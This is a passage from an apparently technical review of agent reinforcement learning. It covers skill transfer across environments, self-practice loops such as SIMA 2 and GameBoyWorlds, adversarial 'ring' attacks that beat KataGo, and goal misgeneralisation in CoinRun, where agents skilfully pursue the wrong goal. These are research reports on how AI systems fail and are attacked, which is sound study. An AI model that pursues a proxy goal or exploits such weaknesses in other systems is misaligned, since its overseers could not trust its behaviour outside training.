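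A safer approach is to generate new test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 mainly because the model had memorised answers.

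They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt. The usual chat format lowered the starting model's score, and training largely restored the score to what the model could reach without that format.

Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too, so contamination does not explain everything. The studies used different models, prompts and training settings, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved. It notes, however, that under any of the competing explanations, almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

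Researchers therefore need to confirm a gain on such a benchmark with newer problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The test has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer.

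## Choosing training domains so that skills transfer

Training a model's weights in one environment can change its performance in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, measured this effect with Llama-3.1-8B and four text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) and ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments). They used GRPO to train the model in one environment at a time for 150 steps, then tested it in the others. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

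The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its performance there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two other starting models. They trained model A on WebShop for 20 steps of reinforcement learning. They trained model B by imitation, mainly on expert demonstrations in ScienceWorld but also on some of model A's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent, with the training environment in bold.

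| Starting model | Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| A | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| A | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| A | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| B | None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| B | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| B | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
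| B | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| B | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training model A on ALFWorld added 47.2 points there but cut its success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. This drop is partly forgetting, because the model had learned to shop only in the 20 steps just before the ALFWorld training. Model B got worse in every environment it did not train on.

### Richer states and harder planning

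Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why some training environments did less damage than others. One is the amount of information in each state, which they measure by the number of characters the agent reads. The other is the difficulty of planning, which they measure by the number of steps in an attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. The last column of the table averages model B's losses in the three environments it did not train on.

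| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

On this account, a crowded state forces the agent to pick out what matters, and a long task forces it to plan instead of relying on habits that suit one environment. Similarity between environments seems to matter less. ALFWorld tasks resemble those in ScienceWorld, yet training on ALFWorld hurt performance on ScienceWorld more than training on Sokoban did.

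Four environments are too few to establish either cause, since any other property that ScienceWorld and Sokoban share would fit as well. Another possible explanation is that an agent loses more in other environments when it learns more in training. To test this, the researchers doubled the Sokoban training to 300 steps, which raised model B's gain there to 68.4 points, more than its 60.6-point gain from ALFWorld. The model still scored higher on WebShop than after ALFWorld training (36.9% compared with 30.5%), but about the same on ScienceWorld (9.7% compared with 10.0%).

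### Adding irrelevant detail

A better test changes only one property of the environment. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the agent's observations in half of its training attempts and kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. For example, an agent told to slice an apple might also read that the wall is blue.

This improved 11 of the 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. For example, it raised model A's WebShop score after ALFWorld training from 15.2% to 23.8%. The summed scores in unfamiliar environments rose by 20% to 30% for model A and 6% to 33% for model B. The paper reports larger percentages for model A, but they do not follow from its own scores. Performance in the training environment changed by at most four points.

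The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it mostly shows reduced damage, since only one of the 15 scores ended above the starting model's. The experiment also does not test the planning explanation, because making the plans harder would change the tasks themselves. The choice of text matters too. For example, the paper suggests describing a monitor that shows a random WebShop page, which would let an agent in ALFWorld read text from a test environment.

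### Earlier fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning

Model B's imitation training seems to have protected the skills it covered. Training on Sokoban cut model A's success rate on WebShop by 56%, from 34.4% to 15.0%, but cut model B's by only 11%. Model B's training examples from WebShop and ALFWorld included failed attempts, so seeing how an environment responds may be enough to help protect those skills.

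Skills that the imitation data did not cover became more fragile. After ALFWorld training, model A's score on Sokoban rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.0%, while model B's fell from 14.1% to 9.8%. This evidence comes from one environment, where all scores were low.

The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off in both training and testing, the success rate of model A after training on ALFWorld rose from 73.0% to 77.0% on ALFWorld itself but fell from 15.2% to 0.8% on WebShop. They suggest that an agent that skips the reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. But they give no scores for the starting models without reasoning, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with training. After training on WebShop, however, both models did better on Sokoban without reasoning.

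### A study that found transfer

Xi, Guo and colleagues got more encouraging results from a similar experiment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items) and BabyAI (a simple grid world). After training in one environment, the models improved in 28 of 40 tests in the other environments. The average gain in those tests was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with 51 and 41 points in the training environment.

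Both studies used WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results can be compared directly:

| Model | WebShop, before and after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld, before and after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, model A | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama, model B | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |

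Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The score in the first environment fell in 15 pairs, but the average change was a loss of only 2.0 points. The WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.3 after training on TextCraft. The largest drop was in the TextCraft score, which fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

Their detailed results do not support their further conclusion that a model does at least as well in the second environment as it would with training there alone. The model did worse in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average shortfall over all pairs was 2.3 points. On BabyAI, it scored only 75.6 after ALFWorld training, compared with 88.8 without it.

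Neither study isolates the reason for the disagreement, but several differences could contribute:

- **Starting point.** Model A had just learned to shop and could lose that skill. The Qwen models began the transfer tests without any such practice. When Xi and colleagues did train a model fully on WebShop first, its score barely fell after ALFWorld training, so a skill may last better once training on it has levelled off.
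- **Model family.** Qwen models also improve with random rewards on some mathematics tests, so they may be unusually easy to improve.
- **Choice of tests.** Training in almost any environment improved performance in BabyAI. Without BabyAI as a test, the larger model's average gain elsewhere falls from 3.4 points to 1.7.
- **Scoring.** WebShop gave partial credit in the Qwen study but only a pass or fail in the Llama study.
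- **Interface.** In the Llama study, the ALFWorld prompt listed the permitted actions at each step. In the Qwen study it did not.

The interface may matter because an agent can come to depend on such a list. BabyAI supplies one, and the larger Qwen model's score on WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list, but the smaller model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list cannot be the whole explanation.

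*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers should vary the rules and interfaces as well as the tasks, because adding tasks under one set of rules does not teach an agent to cope with new ones. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to the harness, which most training keeps fixed.

### Transfer between subjects

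Studies of single-answer problems help explain why some skills improve so easily. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does) and tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models on either 3,000 problems from one subject or 18,000 from all six.

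Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training on problems from the same subject. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three subjects well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out that knowledge. This would make Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics from training on coding puzzles less surprising.

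*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 18 to 26 points. On logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth, its accuracy was at least 88% after training on logic, but 33% or lower after training on other subjects.

The order of training also mattered:

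| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

When the model trained on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give on a four-option test. Training in sequence is therefore not always safe, even though Xi and colleagues found only small losses. Their environments look very different from one another, which may help a model keep the skills separate, while mathematics and science questions look much alike.

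Training on mixed subjects avoids a fixed order, but the subjects can still interfere with each other. In the Guru experiments, mixed training matched or beat training on a single subject, though it also used six times as many problems. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *One Step, One Lead* that mixed training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell short of separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and by a smaller margin in code.

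They attribute part of the loss to updates that undo each other, as when one update makes a token less likely and the next makes it more likely again. Comparing the directions of two subjects' weight updates at a single moment can miss these reversals. In their tests, reversals correlated with later damage at 0.40, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.69. Their remedy prioritizes one subject at each step and discourages reversals on that subject's tokens. With it, a 30-billion-parameter model's average score was 5.7% higher than with the best alternative they tested.

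### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

The training method also affects transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned with GRPO from correct answers, and another imitated solutions written by a larger model. Each column of the table gives the average score on four benchmarks. "Other reasoning" includes science, coding and planning, and "other tasks" includes conversation and following instructions.

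| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's token probabilities less than imitation did. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for another copy trained to imitate shorter solutions. Training a model on its own attempts puts less pressure on its general style than training it to copy another model's text.

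Much of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The starting model had no instruction tuning, so it may have failed partly because it answered in the wrong format. Huan and colleagues calculate a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. The copy that imitated shorter solutions scored 741.5% for other reasoning, against 79.6% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, largely because its gain in mathematics, the divisor, was so small.

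### From human-chosen tasks to self-generated ones

People chose the training problems or environments in all of these experiments. A proposer's tasks may have different effects, because the proposer also changes their difficulty and variety during training.

One of the Guru experiments suggests that training on harder mathematics problems can weaken basic coding. Cheng and colleagues trained a model either on all their mathematics problems or on only the harder ones. Using only the harder problems raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered it on HumanEval, a test of basic coding, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Accuracy did not fall on some harder tests outside mathematics, and it rose on one. A proposer that favors difficult mathematics problems could have the same side effect, and a mathematics benchmark would not reveal it.

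SPADE's self-generated games helped far more with logic puzzles than with competition mathematics, which is consistent with logic needing its own practice. But the agent didn't write its own environments in any of the Llama experiments, so the effect of richer states or harder planning there is unknown.

### Learning how to improve

If particular skills transfer poorly, the ability to improve might transfer better. *AREX-2* (Qian, Li et al., 2026) proposes that judging a result, deciding what to change and continuing after a setback are much the same in any subject. It describes the total improvement on a task as roughly r̄ × T*, where r̄ is the average gain in a productive round and T* is the number of productive rounds. An agent that gains two points a round for 20 rounds gains 40 points in total, twice as many as one that gains four points a round but stalls after five rounds.

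The researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights as follows:

1. A teacher model turned code repositories and programming-contest problems into tasks with numerical scores.
2. A teacher agent worked on each task for many rounds, seeing its score after each one.
3. The researchers kept runs with high final scores, including their failed rounds.
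4. The new model learned to imitate the steps that made progress, with the earlier failures still visible to it.

This is imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the learner did not generate the tasks. The researchers then tested the model on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The training data included no web-research examples beyond those used for the earlier AREX models. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 84.0% as the average number of model calls per question rose from 47 to 143, even though the agent was never told whether its answers were right.

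An earlier AREX model with 122 billion weights scored more than 12 points lower at about 140 calls. Qian and colleagues interpret this as evidence of transfer, but the earlier model also started from an older Qwen model. A fair control would be the newer Qwen model trained on the web-research data alone.

In a separate test on machine-learning tasks, training accounted for only part of the gain. The untrained model scored 28.8, and written guidance and more rounds raised its score to 68.2. Training raised the score to 81.8 with the same guidance and number of rounds.

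In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach an agent to carry what it learns from one task to the next. In their game FrozenLake-Obscure, the agent crosses a grid with holes using four buttons, A to D. Each new environment assigns the buttons to different directions, and the agent may fall into a hole before it works out where each button moves it. After each task, it writes a hint that it can read during the next one.

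Training rewards a hint based on how well the agent does on the tasks that follow it. Suppose the agent writes a hint after the first of four tasks, then fails the second and passes the third and fourth. The hint earns the average of 0, 1 and 1, or 0.67, plus a small reward for correct formatting, which this example ignores. If hints written at the same point in other attempts earn 0.5 on average, training makes the agent more likely to write this one.

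The success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the two tasks therefore grew from 10 percentage points to 31. This is good evidence that the model got better at using experience, since better play alone would also have helped on the first task.

The evidence for transfer to other domains is weaker. Training also improved the model's performance on Alchemy-Random, a game of discovering recipes, and on simulated computer-terminal tasks, neither of which it had practised. But the agent did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones, so it showed no visible learning from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues note that the tasks in a sequence had little in common. The agent did improve when it repeated the same terminal task.

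They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model in three environments: inferring equations from data, controlling a physical system and finding low-weight paths across a grid. It scored close to Qwen3.8-Max, one of the strongest Qwen models, though they ran Qwen3.8-Max at low reasoning effort. The tests used new and longer sequences from the same three domains, so they measure generalisation within those domains.

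Before training, the model did worse on later grid tasks, when it could read its own hints, than on the first, but after training it did better on the later ones. Agents with fixed weights often do worse because of their own misleading notes, and these results suggest that training the weights can teach a model to write and use better ones. The researchers designed all these environments so that earlier experience would help, but it may not help on tasks that an agent generates for itself.

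## Training in simulated worlds and testing in unseen ones

WebShop and ALFWorld differ in their goals, rules and form of text, so when an agent trained in one does badly in the other, it is hard to tell which difference is the cause. Simulated worlds make this easier because a program builds them from separate parts, and researchers can change one part while keeping the rest.

XLand, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind built for training agents, was designed around this idea. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define an XLand task as a combination of three parts:

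- The world is the layout of the ground and the starting positions of the objects and players.
- The game gives each player a goal, built from simple conditions such as holding, seeing or being near something. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is to stay out of sight.
- The co-players are the policies that control the other players.

A player earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which its goal is met. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow sphere. On open ground with both spheres in view, the player only has to walk to the nearer one. If walls hide the spheres along the way, the player also needs memory. An agent that succeeds on open ground but fails among the walls probably understands the goal but loses track of the route.

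### How many levels an agent needs

In procedural generation, a program creates each level of a game from random numbers. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used it to build 16 simple video games with an almost unlimited supply of levels. For each game, they trained each agent for 200 million steps of play on a set of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested it on new levels.

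In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, larger training sets eventually improved performance on the training levels too, perhaps because practice on some levels prepared the agent for others.

In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order, starting each attempt at level one and stopping at the first failure. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

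These were small networks trained from scratch, so the figure of 10,000 does not necessarily apply to pretrained models. The tests also used new levels of the same game, so they measured in-domain generalisation.

### XLand and AdA

The 2021 XLand agent had to handle new games as well as new layouts. After training on about 700,000 games, it earned at least some reward on every test task that people could solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. Earning some reward is a weak standard, and Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any one task. For example, it would keep experimenting until it recognised that it had reached its goal. Another 100 million training steps on a new task, about 30 minutes of computation, could greatly improve its score, whereas training from scratch often failed completely.

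DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) also varied the rules in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The system can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to discover it by experimenting.

The team's agent, AdA, trained on episodes of one to six trials at the same task, with each trial lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured policies that used early trials to find out what would help in later ones. During testing, AdA could adapt to a new task within minutes. But its weights stayed fixed and its memory was cleared after each episode, so it kept nothing for the next task, and this adaptation does not count as self-improvement.

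Extra trials raised AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players both improved with more trials. AdA improved at least as quickly as the players on most of these tasks, though the players complained of lag. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, AdA first tried different combinations and sometimes reached a dead end. After finding the solution, AdA carried it out more efficiently in later trials.

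Agents trained on a more varied pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. Choosing training tasks near the limit of the agent's ability also worked much better than choosing them at random.

The generator still limited what AdA could learn, because the new tasks it produced were mostly new combinations of familiar objects and conditions. AdA failed a hand-designed task that human players could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This situation almost never arises in XLand.

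### SIMA 2: practising in an unfamiliar game

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Unlike AdA, it starts from a pretrained model, a small version of Gemini.

People supplied much of the agent's initial skill. Most of its training data were recordings of human play with written instructions. In some recordings, one person gave live instructions while another played. Gemini added examples of reasoning and dialogue. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that came mainly from people, each with its own success check. Without this training, the small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger one completed 7.0%.

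The team kept several games out of this training, including Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft it completed 26 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 completed two. These gains show transfer from earlier training, not self-improvement, and some of the gain in Minecraft probably came from material about the game in Gemini's training data. ASKA is a better test of transfer because it was released only in 2024, so that data probably contained less about it.

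SIMA 2 then practised in a new world as follows:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. It can also use earlier scores to concentrate on weak skills.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as a success.
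4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats with the updated agent.

This loop needs no new human demonstrations and no access to the game's internal data. However, the developers had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences between pairs of attempts. They tested the loop in three ways, each time comparing the agent with SIMA 2 before practice:

| Practice | Test | Result | Measure |
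|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of tasks in ASKA | The same tasks | From success on under a quarter of tasks to success on all of them | Gemini's scores |
| Tasks from the task setter in ASKA | Progress through ASKA's early stages, with a person giving instructions | Much further than before, including building a shelter within an hour | Milestones in the game |
| City scenes generated by Genie 3 | Natural scenes generated by Genie 3 | Better on most tasks | Gemini's scores |

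The fixed-task experiment did not use the task setter. The agent's average score rose above that of people with several hours' experience of ASKA. But it was tested on tasks it had practised, and the model that scored the test had also provided its training rewards.

The second result is more convincing because it depends on what the agent built. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter concentrated on it. The result still shows improvement only in the game the agent had practised.

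Only the third experiment tested whether practice in one world helped in another. It used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive, photorealistic scenes from a description. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised, such as walking to a red mushroom. The controls, the scene generator and the main skill, navigation, were the same in both settings. The result is good early evidence that navigation skills can carry over to new surroundings, but it provides little evidence about crafting or combat.

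SIMA 2's earlier training also reduced the original Gemini model's scores, by a relative 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on advanced science questions. These figures don't cover the later practice in ASKA. The paper gives no scores in other games after that practice, so it is unclear whether the agent forgot any of what it had learned in those games.

### GameBoyWorlds: from a game to its sequel

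*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) sets a stricter test, using two games from each of five series: Pokémon, Legend of Zelda, Deja Vu, Sword of Hope and Bomberman. An agent may practise only in the first game of each series. It must learn from its own play, without demonstrations, instructions or game-specific rewards. The test then covers 50 short tasks in each of the ten games, such as catching a Pokémon or unlocking a door. A program checks success by comparing part of the screen with a stored image.

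Without practice, the best of the five models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. The proprietary models all came from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, so stronger models might have done better.

The researchers tried three forms of self-improvement on Gemma-4-31B, an open model that completed 40.7% of tasks without practice.

A network separate from Gemma learns from exploration to predict the next screen after each button press. Gemma then sees the predicted screen for every button and picks the most promising button. Gemma's weights do not change.

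Gemma proposes tasks, attempts them and judges whether it succeeded. It writes advice based on each success and practises the task again from slightly different starting points. It then trains on the attempts it judged successful, with the advice removed, which updates its weights.

A small network plays the game and earns a reward for reaching screens unlike those it has seen. Gemma reviews the most surprising stretches of play and writes guides from them, noting for example that a player of Deja Vu must select the eye icon before clicking on an object to inspect it. Relevant advice from the guides goes into the prompt during the test, so only the harness changes.

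| Method | What changes | Tasks completed, all ten games |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | – | 40.7% |
| Predicting the next screen | A separate network | About 39.3% |
| Practising its own tasks | Gemma's weights | 22.6% |
| Writing guides | Notes in the harness | 41.5% |

The agent's success rate fell most when it practised its own tasks, from 38.8% to 8.2% in Pokémon Red, where it had practised, and from 36.0% to 4.0% in Pokémon Crystal, where it had not. The losses were larger in the unfamiliar games, but the fall in Pokémon Red shows that the practice itself was faulty. Ashok and colleagues suspect that Gemma often misjudged whether it had completed a task, which would mean it was learning to imitate failures.

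SIMA 2 also trained on attempts scored by a model, and it improved. It had already learned from a lot of human play, and its developers had checked the scorer against human preferences. Either of these differences could explain the contrast, and so could the choice of model and training method.

The average gain from the guides was only four more tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Their effect varied between games. In Bomberman Pocket, which the agent had never practised, success rose from 72% to 88%, or eight more tasks out of 50. In both Deja Vu games, success fell by at least a quarter of its original value.

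In a separate part of the benchmark, agents play a whole game. Models have so much prior knowledge of the official Pokémon games that an agent can succeed in them without learning. Models answered questions about how to progress through Pokémon Red and Crystal almost perfectly, but got less than 30% right for two fan-made games, Pokémon Brown and Prism. An agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash soon obtained its first Pokémon in Red and reached the next city. In Brown it never left the starting town, and it failed to obtain a first Pokémon in either fan-made game. Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference, although Brown also has a harder start because the player must travel to another town for the first Pokémon.

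### KataGo and unfamiliar opponents

In XLand's terms, a test can also change only the co-player and keep the world and the game the same. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo.

Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the weights. The researchers began with weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

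The first successful attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo did not examine possible continuations before each move. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. A simple restriction on passing stopped this, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the restricted version. This attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million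 positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker, even though it won against a program that beats professionals. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which such a ring was forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but became effective again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in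 case the weakness came from the network's design.

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined by the defender per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
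| Same, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same newly trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and the newly trained attacker rarely won when KataGo searched more deeply. But each defence worked best against attacks KataGo had already faced. The newly trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as its opponent, and its rings differed from earlier ones in ways that would hardly matter to a human player.

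Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself rarely faces strategies it would not choose. However, the researchers did not test a different training method, so the cause could also be something more general about deep learning.

Self-play had made KataGo extremely strong against opponents that play good Go, but its record against them did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack. The attackers were built to find its worst mistakes, so their win rates do not predict how often ordinary opponents would beat it. But a language model that generates its own practice tasks may have similar blind spots, as the proposer with a planted false belief did.

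### From virtual worlds to robots

A robot practicing in the physical world, like an agent practicing in ASKA, receives no built-in signal of whether it has completed a task, so its reward must come from another source. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour and colleagues used a foundation model's estimates of task completion to provide that reward. The SIMA Team hopes that skills learned in virtual worlds will eventually transfer to robots, but it tested SIMA 2 only in virtual worlds.

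Robots also lack some of the conveniences that made the experiments above possible. The GameBoyWorlds emulator can restore exactly the same starting state as often as needed, and KataGo's attackers could play huge numbers of games against a frozen opponent. A robot has to practise in real time, and a person or machine has to put the objects back after each attempt.

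## Checking which goal the agent has learned

An agent that succeeds in a new setting has kept its skills, but its success does not show which goal it will use them to pursue. Two goals can require the same actions throughout training and in every test that resembles training. Researchers can distinguish them only in a situation where the two goals require different actions, and a harder level or an unfamiliar world may not create one.

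An agent's goal here means the outcome that its behaviour keeps leading to as circumstances change, whether or not the network has anything like a human wish. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent acts competently in a new setting but earns little reward, because its behaviour fits a different goal from the one its designers intended. Such an agent may do more harm than one that has lost its skill and bumps into walls, because it can still skilfully reach the wrong place.

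### The moved coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a procedurally generated game that Cobbe and colleagues built. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level earned the same reward. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

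| Position of the coin | Reward for heading to the coin | Reward for heading to the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end (training) | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhere else (test) | 10 | 0, unless the agent runs into the coin on the way |

The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had no trouble with the enemies and obstacles, so a test on new levels with the coin in its usual place would have shown excellent generalisation.

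Even the test with moved coins needs a baseline, because an agent can pick up a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and after passing it, kept moving to the right.

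When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere in a level.

Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably there. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though its training had not determined whether the goal was colour or shape.

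An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward in training. In one game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some simpler goal must match the reward in training but not afterwards. A self-improving loop is designed to meet the first condition. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the right goal, because the outcome also depends on what is easiest for the network to learn.

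Their formal definition compares two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes in the test:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

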